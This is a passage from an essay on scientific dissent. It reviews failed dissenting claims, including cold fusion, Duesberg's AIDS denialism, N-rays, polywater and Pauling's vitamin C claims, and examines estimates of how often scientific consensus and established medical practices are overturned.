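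None of this justifies refusing the test. Gorski thinks the evidence was probably too thin by present standards for a large trial, but he describes one that doctors could have run in the 1960s, using X-rays before and after treatment instead of endoscopy. It would have been cheap and might have settled the matter. If Elgaco had cleared the infection in everyone, and relapse rates had matched those later seen in Perth, about 42 of the 50 patients on the usual treatment would have relapsed within a year, against about 11 of the 50 on Elgaco. Even hostile professors would have noticed that difference. If Elgaco had cleared only a quarter of infections, as some early treatments did in the 1980s, about 34 of the patients taking it would have relapsed, still against 42 on the usual treatment. A sceptic could have put that difference down to chance, and Lykoudis would have been remembered as a failed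 dissenter even though he was right.

Lykoudis can consistently be counted as a vindicated dissenter, because he argued for a claim that contradicted the specialists of his day and proved true. But the count of failures must then include the many other doctors who had large practices, grateful patients and no usable records, and whose claims proved false. These doctors are harder to find. Historians looked for Lykoudis's papers because Marshall and Warren had succeeded, and they have no such reason to look for those of a provincial doctor whose infectious theory of some other disease proved wrong.

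## Dissenters who were wrong

Historians still remember some failed dissenters for their eminence or the trouble they caused. Several started with better credentials than Wegener or Marshall, and some started with more support.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Because nuclei repel each other, physicists held that a useful amount of fusion requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons had passed a current between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. Palladium absorbs deuterium, and they believed that the nuclei were fusing inside the metal. As evidence, they reported that the cell gave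 off more heat than the current or any chemical reaction could explain.

Fleischmann and Pons were serious scientists. Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists and had worked with palladium and deuterium for about forty years, according to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a sympathetic history written partly by people who work in the field. Pons told a congressional committee that they had spent $100,000 of their own money on the project over five years (Physics Today, December 1989), so they presumably believed in it. Within weeks, other laboratories were also reporting excess heat. The university's president suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million to a cold fusion institute.

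Physicists could check the claim without measuring any heat. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), which a panel of scientists wrote for the US Department of Energy, sets out the calculation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, about equally often. Each reaction releases a known amount of energy, so a given amount of heat requires a given number of particles. The reaction that makes neutrons releases about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so for one watt:

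1 joule per second ÷ 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per reaction ≈ 1.9 × 10¹² reactions per second

A cell producing a watt by ordinary fusion would emit enough neutrons to kill anyone who stood beside it for about an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than ordinary fusion would have emitted while producing the heat they claimed, so their own data contradicted the simplest version of their claim before anyone had tried to repeat the experiment. Some supporters suggested that the energy went straight into vibrations of the metal. The panel replied that fusion would still leave helium or tritium behind, and nobody had reported helium in the electrodes examined by then.

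Most of the laboratories that tried the cold fusion experiment found nothing. Sandia National Laboratories ran cells of the Utah type for up to 45 days without detecting heat, tritium or neutrons, according to summaries prepared for the Department of Energy (1989). The Sandia team recorded "unexpected" false positives, including single neutrons and bursts, which suggests that researchers hoping for a positive result could easily have found one. Georgia Tech announced in April that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was responding to warmth.

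But no single experiment settled the matter. Even the strongest proponents agreed that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could blame any negative result on a cell that had failed to work. The panel therefore wrote that it could not categorically disprove every claim. It found the evidence unconvincing and advised against special funding, but supported modest spending on careful experiments.

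Messinger and colleagues think scientists rejected cold fusion too quickly. They argue that most of the 1989 experiments were not real replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had published few details of how they prepared the palladium or loaded it with deuterium. Later researchers reported that heat appeared only above about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, a ratio that is hard to reach. Failing to reproduce an undisclosed procedure proves little, but Fleischmann and Pons had chosen not to disclose it, and a better procedure would not explain the missing neutrons in their own cells. Sandia also used other methods to load palladium with 0.9 and 1.6 deuterium atoms per metal atom, and found no charged particles.

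They also argue that if cold fusion were real, rejecting it would deprive the world of a cheap, clean source of energy, so the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence *against* it. This is a somewhat persuasive reason to investigate cold fusion, but the panel estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on experiments. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also promise limitless energy, so a large promised benefit can't lower the standard of evidence very far.

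Fleischmann and Pons stood by their claim. They accused *Nature* of sensationalism and called editorial conformity a form of "cultural fascism". In the 1990s they continued their work in France with Japanese money. Four American and Canadian scientists who reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review panel finds no proof of cold fusion*.

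Cold fusion researchers persuaded the Department of Energy to review the evidence again in 2004. A third of the 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred, but the department's overall conclusion, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore* (2005), was that the claims were no more convincing than 15 years earlier. Google later funded about a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers, at a cost that ITER's *Cold fusion* (2019) puts at $10 million. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), by Curtis Berlinguette and other members of the programme, reported no evidence of the effect, but said the 1989 verdict was perhaps premature because the required conditions were so hard to produce. ITER, an international project to build a hot fusion reactor, quotes the result as "no evidence whatsoever" and omits that reservation.

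A smaller version of the idea may survive. Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, reports an experiment suggesting that a metal environment affects how deuterium fuses. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes thriving research on fusion with exotic atoms, which won't solve the energy crisis. But the Utah claim was mainly that a tabletop cell could produce useful heat by fusion. Specialists have not accepted that in 37 years, so it counts as a failure, although Messinger and colleagues expect the verdict to change.

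### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped identify the first known cancer-causing gene in a virus in 1970, and the US National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1986. The next year he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was harmless and could not cause AIDS. He later claimed that recreational drugs and AZT, the first drug that doctors gave against HIV, caused most AIDS in America and Europe. In Africa he blamed malnutrition and long-familiar infections.

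Some of Duesberg's objections were reasonable in 1987. Researchers could find the virus in only a tiny fraction of the immune cells that AIDS patients were losing. Most infected people stayed well for years, and antibodies, which HIV tests detect, are often a sign that the body has beaten an infection. In the New York Times obituary that adamfoxie (2026) reposted as *Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers*, David Sanders, a virologist who was a graduate student in Duesberg's department, says Duesberg "correctly pointed out" that nobody fully understood how HIV caused disease. Marshall's critics could have raised similar objections about his bacterium.

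But a cause can be well established before anyone understands how it works, and researchers could test Duesberg's rival claim that drugs caused AIDS. If he was right, drug users without HIV should also get it. Researchers in Vancouver followed 715 gay men for a median of more than eight years, and all 136 cases of AIDS occurred among the men with HIV, although many of the uninfected men used the same drugs. AZT could not have caused the epidemic either, since doctors first reported AIDS in 1981 and AZT came into general use in 1987.

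Perhaps the clearest test came from people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly. Many caught HIV in the early 1980s from clotting factor made from donated blood, but Duesberg suggested that the clotting factor itself was damaging their immune systems. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues published death rates for the whole British haemophiliac population. Among patients with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 had died each year before 1985. Afterwards the rate stayed at 8 among the uninfected, who also needed clotting factor, but reached 81 among the infected by 1991–92. In 1996 doctors began to combine drugs that block HIV's enzymes, and American deaths from AIDS fell by more than half within two years.

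None of this changed Duesberg's position before he died on 13 January 2026. According to *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026), a hostile opinion column in Gulf Today, he accused Anthony Fauci, the head of the US institute for infectious diseases, of mass murder for promoting AZT. His critics could be just as heated. Robert Gallo, a co-discoverer of HIV, once told a journalist that he could not respond to Duesberg "without shrieking".

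The dispute had its worst consequences in South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki called AZT toxic and refused to provide it, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. In 2000 he invited Duesberg and other dissenters to join an advisory panel. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that reduces transmission from mother to child, even though the manufacturer had offered it free. It also delayed $72 million that an international fund had awarded to the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

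Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated what this cost between 2000 and 2005. For each year they took the number of AIDS deaths and multiplied it by the gap between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, for example, 320,000 people died, 23 per cent of patients were getting treatment, and the researchers judged that 50 per cent could have been:

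320,000 × (0.50 − 0.23) = 86,400 lives

In total, 334,300 lives were lost over the six years. Each patient would have lived an average of 6.7 years longer, for a total of about 2.2 million years of life. The researchers estimated that another 35,000 babies were born with preventable HIV infections, resulting in the loss of 1.6 million years of life.

The estimate depends most on how many patients South Africa could have treated. It falls to 226,800 lives lost if coverage had reached only 40 per cent by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if coverage had reached 70 per cent. The researchers' choice of 50 per cent looks cautious, because neighbouring Botswana reached 85 per cent and Namibia 71 per cent. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, had already made a separate estimate of how many deaths could have been prevented if the whole country had treated people at the same rate as the Western Cape,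 a province that defied national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her result as 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two totals are similar in scale, though their closeness is partly luck because they cover different years.

These estimates measure the harm done by a government's decisions, and nobody has worked out how much of that harm to attribute to Duesberg. Mbeki might have found other reasons to refuse the drugs. The Gulf Today column suggests that the worldwide toll of patients refusing AZT because of Duesberg may run into the millions, but it gives no calculation.

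### N-rays and polywater

Other failed claims began with honest mistakes in the laboratory. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected it by watching a faint spark or a glowing screen become slightly brighter. Over the next three years about 100 scientists and doctors wrote some 300 papers on N-rays, and many reported seeing the effect.

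Physicists elsewhere saw no sign of N-rays, and in 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism, and the observers kept reading off the positions of the lines. Belief in N-rays collapsed outside France almost at once and inside France within a few years. Blondlot never accepted that he had imagined them. The chemist Irving Langmuir later cited the episode when he listed the symptoms of what he called pathological science.

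Polywater was a real substance that chemists misidentified. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensing in very thin glass tubes became thick, froze far below 0 °C and boiled far above 100 °C. Boris Deryagin, a leading authority on surfaces and thin films, took over the work in Moscow and concluded that it was a new and more stable form of water. American researchers measured its infrared spectrum in 1969 and found that it matched no known substance. They proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer, and hundreds of papers followed.

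The liquid formed in such tiny amounts that chemists found it hard to analyse. Denis Rousseau at Bell Laboratories found sodium, chloride and other impurities in his samples, and a very similar spectrum in sweat wrung from his shirt after handball. Other samples contained silica from the tubes. In 1973 Deryagin agreed that impurities explained the liquid's strange properties. He is the only main dissenter in these cases to have publicly conceded.

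Blondlot and Deryagin weren't quite dissenters when they began. When Blondlot announced N-rays in 1903, X-rays had been discovered only eight years earlier, and physicists had not ruled out other new kinds of radiation. He became a dissenter when he kept defending N-rays after nearly all other physicists had rejected them.

### Benveniste, Pauling and the arsenic bacterium

After his test failed, Jacques Benveniste compared the investigators' visit to a witch-hunt. The investigators had also noted that a maker of homeopathic remedies was paying two of his co-authors, though this does not show that anyone cheated. A British group that carefully repeated the experiment in 1993 found no effect from high dilutions. By then Benveniste had moved on to a stranger claim, that he could record the water's signal on a computer and play it back into other water. Researchers funded by the US Department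 of Defense tested this with his team's help and found no reproducible effect.

Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds, published a best-seller in 1970 recommending large doses of vitamin C against colds. He then claimed that it also prolonged the lives of cancer patients. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, compared 100 terminally ill patients who had taken 10 grams a day with 1,000 similar patients from the hospital's records. Those on the vitamin survived about four times as long, an average of 210 days against 50.

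But Cameron had not assigned patients to the two groups at random. If doctors had declared his patients untreatable at an earlier stage of their illness, they would have lived longer afterwards even without the vitamin. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, reported in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit in either. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, which might have weakened their immune systems. This was a fair objection, and the clinic met it in the second trial by enrolling patients who had not had chemotherapy. He then complained that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon, and he accused them of misrepresenting his work. He was slightly right about colds. In trials, adults who take vitamin C every day have colds about 8 per cent shorter, but most people catch just as many.

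The most recent case began in December 2010, when Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus, and even build arsenic into its DNA. Biologists held that all known life needs phosphorus. The team had grown the bacterium in a medium with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus, and found arsenic in the extracted DNA. NASA, which funded the work, announced it at a press conference.

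Critics replied within days that the medium still contained traces of phosphorus and that the team had not washed the DNA thoroughly. *Science* published eight critical comments in 2011. In 2012 two groups showed that the bacterium cannot grow without phosphorus and that its DNA, once properly cleaned, has no detectable arsenic bonded into it. The bacterium is very good at surviving arsenic and scavenging phosphorus. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025 because the experiments did not support the main conclusion, but did not allege misconduct. Wolfe-Simon and her co-authors objected to the retraction.

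### How much they resembled Wegener and Marshall

An observer who knew only how these people started would have had trouble picking the winners.

| Dissenter | Position at the time | Where the claim appeared | Early support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Junior lecturer, trained in astronomy | German journals, then a book | A minority of geologists |
| Marshall | Trainee physician | *The Lancet* | Groups in several countries |
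| Blondlot | Professor of physics | Proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences | Dozens of observers, mostly French |
| Fleischmann | Fellow of the Royal Society | An electrochemistry journal | Several laboratories reported heat |
| Duesberg | Professor, member of the National Academy of Sciences | *Cancer Research* | A small group of scientists |
| Benveniste | Laboratory head at a national institute | *Nature* | Four other laboratories |

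The dissenters who were wrong had more impressive credentials than those who were right. Historians mostly remember the failures of eminent people, because an unknown person with a false theory rarely gets into *Nature* or attracts a visit from its editor, so this difference doesn't mean that credentials count against a dissenter. The table does show that a dissenter can hold a university chair, publish in a good journal and have a few early confirmations, yet still be completely wrong.

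Opposition doesn't separate dissenters who were right from those who were wrong either. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) compared papers in thirteen journals that had attracted formal critical comments with papers that had not. In *Physical Review D*, a physics journal, about 15 per cent of the criticised papers were among the 5 per cent most cited of their year. Citations measure attention, and cold fusion received plenty of that, so this result is little evidence of which papers were right. But it does suggest that critics tend to choose prominent papers, and most dissenters never attract enough attention for specialists to refute them in print.

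### Nobel laureates

Having been right before does not make scientists safe guides when they dissent, even if they have won a Nobel Prize. Pauling is the best-known example, but Williamson (2026), in *The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive*, writes that history is full of laureates who went on to promote quackery and pseudoscience.

Several of them joined the causes already described. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize in 1993 for a method of copying DNA, doubted that HIV causes AIDS and wrote the foreword to Duesberg's 1996 book on the subject. Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 medicine prize for discovering HIV. The next year, in a journal whose editorial board he chaired, he reported that highly diluted DNA gives off radio signals, a claim close to Benveniste's. Mesa writes in *Luc Montagnier, Virologist who Codiscovered HIV, Dies at Age 89* that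 his later views alienated many of his colleagues. Brian Josephson, who won the physics prize in 1973 for predicting how current flows between superconductors, has defended telepathy, water memory and cold fusion.

Julian Schwinger, one of the great theoretical physicists of the twentieth century, tried to explain how cold fusion might work. His biographers, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, attribute this largely to the sympathy for underdogs he developed after other theorists dismissed one of his own programmes with contempt. Messinger and colleagues admire his open-mindedness, but the unfair treatment he had received was no evidence that Fleischmann and Pons were right.

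These examples don't show that laureates are more prone to baseless views than other scientists. More than 600 people have won the science prizes, and the usual lists of laureates with such views name a dozen or two, or a few per cent. Journalists are also more likely to report a laureate's belief in telepathy than a retired lecturer's. It would be more useful to know how often laureates who rejected a consensus after winning proved right, but nobody seems to have counted.

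That figure is likely to be unimpressive because the prize is strong evidence for only one claim. It usually comes years after the work, when many other people have checked it, whereas the laureate's next claim has had no such checking. Moving far from the original field can make errors more likely, as when Pauling, a chemist, took up cancer, but it isn't the whole explanation, because Montagnier went wrong about DNA and Schwinger about physics.

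### Dissenters whom no history records

Most failed dissent is never refuted. Physicists, mathematicians and science journalists regularly receive letters from strangers who claim to have disproved Einstein or found a theory of everything, and usually throw the letters away. The few available figures come mainly from institutions that had to handle many such submissions.

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometrical problems, including squaring the circle, because it had received too many and none had worked. Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle with a ruler and compass is impossible, so the academicians were relying on the base rate of success among past submissions. A proof in 1882 showed that every attempt to square the circle this way had to fail.

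The University of Göttingen had a similar experience after 1908, when it began to administer a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It received 621 attempts in the first year and thousands more over the following decades, but none succeeded until Wiles's proof, which won the prize in 1997. The entrants resembled dissenters in that they were mostly amateurs, working alone on a famous problem and sure that they had solved it, but they weren't disputing a consensus, since mathematicians already believed the theorem.

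Today many such authors publish online. Most physicists post their papers on arXiv, a free archive where new authors need an endorsement from an established author and moderators reject some papers. In 2009 the British physicist Philip Gibbs set up an alternative with almost no filter and called it viXra, which is arXiv backwards. It now holds tens of thousands of papers, but specialists rarely read them.

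Some papers on viXra are ordinary mathematics rather than failed dissent, and others may be sound work by people who knew nobody to endorse them. None seems to have overturned a consensus so far, but viXra has so few competent readers that a correct one could go unnoticed for a long time.

Even without reading these theories, we can tell that many are wrong because they contradict each other. If 1,000 people each propose a different replacement for relativity, and no two can both be true, at least 999 are false. Dissenters often agree that the other dissenters are wrong. When Martin Gardner published a survey of pseudoscience in 1952, followers of nearly every movement in it wrote angry letters, but most objected to only one chapter and thought the others excellent.

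## How often settled scientific claims are overturned

A dissenter can be right only where a consensus is wrong. Scientists have discarded so many accepted theories that some philosophers think most current ones are wrong too. People who have tried to count the failures get rates from about 1 per cent to 24 per cent or more, depending mainly on what they count.

### The pessimistic induction

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Their successors treated heat as a weightless fluid, caloric, and nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. These theories explained a good deal, but none of the three substances exists. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) uses a dozen such cases to argue against scientific realists, philosophers who take a theory's success as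 a good reason to think it at least approximately true.

The argument that grew out of his list is called the pessimistic induction:

1. Scientists eventually abandoned most of the successful theories of the past.
2. Present theories do not differ from past ones in any way that would make them safer.
3. So scientists will probably abandon most present theories too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, some realists reply that the reasoning is fallacious, and others that much of an old theory survives in its successor. Laplace, for example, used the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid, to work out the speed of sound in air, but his result didn't depend on that claim and outlasted the theory. The second reply may rescue realism, but it is less relevant to counting dissenters, because someone who denied in 1800 that heat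 is a fluid was right, however much of Laplace's mathematics survived.

The first premise must be that most past theories failed. Moti Mizrahi points out in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* that if only some failed, this gives little reason to doubt any particular present theory. If a tenth failed, the same reasoning would lead us to expect about a tenth of present theories to fail. We can't calculate the proportion from Laudan's list because he picked failed theories and did not count those that survived.

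The second premise is doubtful too. Mizrahi cites the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, who estimated in 2011 that the previous 30 to 40 years accounted for three quarters of all scientific work. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5 per cent of the total. Today's theories have therefore faced far more testing. But Fahrbach's figures also mean that most scientific work is recent and there has been little time to overturn it. By Mizrahi's dates, the phlogiston theory lasted about 77 years and the caloric theory 67, so a theory from 1990 that will eventually be overturned could easily still seem sound.

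### Mizrahi's samples

Mizrahi searched three Oxford reference works (dictionaries of chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science) for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He randomly picked 40 of the 1,046 entries he found and sorted them by whether scientists still accept the thing described. He classed 32 as accepted, including electrons, enzymes and covalent bonds, and three as abandoned, namely the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. He classed the other five, including superstrings and the multiverse, as still in dispute.

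The abandoned share is 7.5 per cent, but with only 40 entries, the share among all 1,046 could easily be anything from about 2 to 20 per cent. Two of his classifications also look wrong. He lists jumping genes as disputed, but Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Biologists also accept epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of existing in miniature from the start. Correcting both would lower the abandoned share to 5 per cent.

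A more serious problem is the source of the sample. A modern dictionary of chemistry mainly covers terms that modern chemists use. Mizrahi notes that these books also have entries on discarded theories, including phlogiston and caloric, but their editors had no reason to cover failed ideas in proportion to their number. A fairer test would sample claims from a reference work from 1900 and count how many still stand.

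Many of the entries aren't claims that anyone could overturn, either. "Ion pair" and "wave packet" are mostly names for things chemists and physicists find useful to discuss. A word can also stay in use after scientists abandon the beliefs that went with it. In the early nineteenth century, most chemists who believed in atoms thought them indivisible. A dissenter who denied this would have been right, but Mizrahi counts the atom among his 32 survivors. He considers a related objection, that words like "atom" and "planet" have changed what they refer to. He replies that most realists now think a word can keep referring to the same thing while beliefs about it change. That may be so, but dissenters usually dispute the beliefs.

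Mizrahi's other samples are weaker. He searched physics articles from the publisher Springer for "posit" and its variants, took 50 results at random, and found 42 posits in current use. A similar search in the life sciences gave 32. He then compared these totals with the 12 on Laudan's list, but comparing the lengths of two lists doesn't give a failure rate. The 42 also include the multiverse, which he had classed as disputed in the first sample. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called an earlier round of this sampling "preliminary", which still seems fair.

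### Theories nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that present scientists are probably missing theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they accept. Scientists often choose a theory by listing the explanations they can think of and using evidence to eliminate all but one. This works only if the true explanation is on the list, and Stanford argues that in the past it often wasn't. Darwin, for instance, thought that the parts of a parent's body send particles to the reproductive organs. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford's argument does not depend on most theories having failed.

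In 1924 Jeffreys ruled out the forces that Wegener had proposed to explain continental drift, but his calculation did not apply to the circulation of hot rock that Holmes suggested three years later.

Stanford's argument is strongest against theories about unobservable things that scientists reach by ruling out alternatives, and much weaker where an instrument shows the thing itself. Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so past failures to think of alternatives are a poor guide to present ones. His reply is partly convincing, because more researchers with better instruments probably do explore more of the possibilities, but nobody can measure how many are left. Stanford's argument gives little support to a particular dissenter's theory, because it concerns theories that nobody has thought of yet.

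### Krauss's list of discoveries

The lowest estimate comes from Alexander Krauss of the London School of Economics. His *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* examines more than 750 major discoveries and reports that scientists have abandoned only 1 per cent of them, or about eight. He also found that scientists had never wholly abandoned a major field or a major method, such as statistics or the use of X-rays. He concludes that scientific knowledge mostly accumulates, which contradicts the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that scientists occasionally replace the basic theories of a whole field in what he called a paradigm shift.

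The physicist Steven Weinberg held a similar view of his own field. Physics World quotes him as calling the birth of Newtonian physics a "mega-paradigm shift" but denying that anything since, including relativity and quantum mechanics, fits Kuhn's description. Judgements like this affect the result of any such count, because treating Newton's dynamics as abandoned gives a higher rate than treating it as a special case of Einstein's.

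The obvious objection is that Krauss started from a list of successes. Krauss (2024) describes how he compiled the list in a separate paper, *Redefining the scientific method*. It contains 761 discoveries, of which 533 won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022. The other 228 come from seven books, all published since 2000, that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries and so would have left out rejected theories such as phlogiston.

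The list also omits the failures that matter most here, which are the consensus views that new discoveries overturned. It counts Marshall and Warren's prize as one discovery that has survived, but doesn't count the view of ulcers that they overturned. Scientists could have replaced every theory they held in 1900 and still score nearly 100 per cent, as long as the replacements were still accepted when the lists were made.

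The Nobel discoveries are better evidence than the rest, because the committees chose them without knowing whether they would hold up. A few have failed. Johannes Fibiger won the 1926 medicine prize for work that seemed to show that a parasitic worm causes stomach cancer in rats, which it does not. Egas Moniz won in 1949 for the lobotomy, which doctors have since abandoned. Enrico Fermi's 1938 physics prize was partly for new radioactive elements, but the ones he thought were heavier than uranium were mostly fragments of split uranium atoms. Even if there are a few more such cases, the failure rate is around 1 per cent. That seems plausible for findings that a committee judged important and well confirmed, often decades after the work, but most textbook claims have never had that much scrutiny. The most recent prizewinning discoveries have also had little time to be overturned.

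### The 95 per cent criterion

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), Peter Vickers argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions. An outsider can apply the test without examining the evidence, which Vickers thinks has grown too vast for any one scientist to master. Claims that fail the test may still be true.

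Mario Alai writes in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that Vickers supports the criterion with a list of 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met it long ago and still stand. Vickers also maintains that whenever scientists rejected a widely held claim, at least about 6 per cent of specialists had still been debating it.

Thirty surviving claims are weaker evidence than they seem. If one in ten of the claims that meet the criterion were false, and scientists had since identified every false one, 30 claims chosen at random would all survive only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If one in 20 were false, they would all survive about 21 per cent of the time. So even a random sample of 30 could not rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, and Vickers did not choose his at random. His claim that history contains no counterexample is much stronger, but it relies on percentages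 of agreement that nobody measured at the time. A historian who knows that a theory failed will look for people who doubted it, and can usually find some.

The rejection of continental drift is an obvious test of Vickers's criterion. Branch (2024), *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, reviews the book that develops the criterion and reports that Vickers, in a chapter on the belief that continents don't move, concludes that it met neither the 95 per cent condition nor the diversity condition. This seems right worldwide, but a survey of American geologists in 1930 might well have found 95 per cent against drift, and anyone who relied on it would have been misled. The requirement that the community be international is therefore important.

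The number of human chromosomes may be a better counterexample. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that people have 48. Several other researchers got the same count, and textbooks repeated it for 30 years. One group in Sweden abandoned a study of liver cells because they could find only 46. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed that the correct number is 46. Nobody had surveyed the specialists, but probably fewer than one in 20 would have objected to 48 in 1950.

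Vickers could reply that there were too few of these specialists or that they were too much alike. Branch complains that this sort of reply comes too easily. Nineteenth-century classical physics looks like another counterexample, but Vickers answers that its community was not diverse because about 99 per cent of the physicists were men. He admits that this may seem a "cheap" way out, and Branch agrees. Branch adds that Vickers requires a diversity of perspectives but never defines it. Stricter requirements for the community make Vickers's criterion safer but reduce the number of claims it covers.

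Alai objects instead that Vickers doesn't explain why the criterion works. If scientists can reach 95 per cent agreement by following one another, past successes give little assurance that the next consensus will be right. Vickers offers two explanations. Sometimes new instruments let scientists observe what they had only inferred, as happened with the movement of continents. And because scientists gain prestige by finding mistakes, he argues, well over 5 per cent would object if there were still room for doubt. But he concedes that the pressure to conform may be even stronger now than in Kuhn's time, and in the end he relies on the historical record alone.

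Alai tries to fill the gap with successful predictions. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within 1 degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from Newton's theory. A random guess would come that close about 2 times in 360, so Alai puts the probability that the hypotheses behind the prediction were true at 1 − 1/180, or more than 99 per cent.

That calculation leaves out the base rate. The figure of 1/180 is the chance that the prediction would succeed if the theory were false, which differs from the chance that the theory is false given that the prediction succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the success multiplies the odds by at most 180. A theory that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would reach only about 15 per cent:

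1/999 × 180 = 180/999, which is a probability of 180/1,179 ≈ 15%

Alai answers that scientists don't pick theories at random and have reliable ways of finding true ones. They probably do start with better odds than 1 in 1,000, but that claim needs its own evidence. Newton's theory is also an awkward example, because it is strictly false. In 1859 Le Verrier used it again when he proposed an unseen planet near the Sun to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades but never found the planet, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without it.

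Alai draws a more cautious conclusion than his arithmetic suggests. He thinks 95 per cent agreement shows only that some part of a claim will last, and he doesn't think anyone can tell in advance which part. A dissenter who attacks one detail of a well-supported theory may therefore have a better chance of being right than one who rejects the whole theory.

### Medical reversals

Doctors have had to give up established treatments far more often than 1 per cent of the time. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or simpler alternative. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 original articles, 3,017 reported randomised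 trials of a medical practice. Of those trials, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. The established practice failed in 415 trials. The researchers excluded 19 of these because systematic reviews contradicted them, and counted the other 396 as reversals.

One reversal concerned the thigh-length compression stockings that stroke guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who did not. The stockings also caused more adverse events, which affected 5 per cent of wearers and 1 per cent of the others. Another reversal concerned surgery for torn knee cartilage, which American surgeons were performing more than 465,000 times a year. Among patients who also had knee arthritis, those who started with physiotherapy could use the joint about as well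 after six months as those who started with surgery.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, also counted reversals, in three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. They found 64 among 1,542 randomised trials, or 4 per cent, and took the low figure as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. But 1,047 of those trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because doctors had not yet adopted them. The 64 reversals are 13 per cent of the 495 trials that tested established practices.

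| Reversals as a share of | General journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 396 of 7,036 (6%) | 64 of 5,592 (1%) |
| All randomised trials | 396 of 3,017 (13%) | 64 of 1,542 (4%) |
| Trials of established practices | 396 of 1,644 (24%) | 64 of 495 (13%) |

The 13 per cent figures in the two columns have different denominators. With the same denominator, the rate in the general journals is at least about twice the rate in the cancer journals. An earlier count by some of the same researchers gave an even higher rate. Of 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2001 and 2010 that tested an established practice, 146 (40 per cent) found against it.

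These percentages cover only the practices that were tested, not all medical practices. Researchers tend to test an established practice when they already doubt it, and nobody runs a trial to see whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin. The failure rate is therefore higher among tested practices than among all practices. But some trials that would have counted as reversals are never published. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 per cent of negative trials go unreported.

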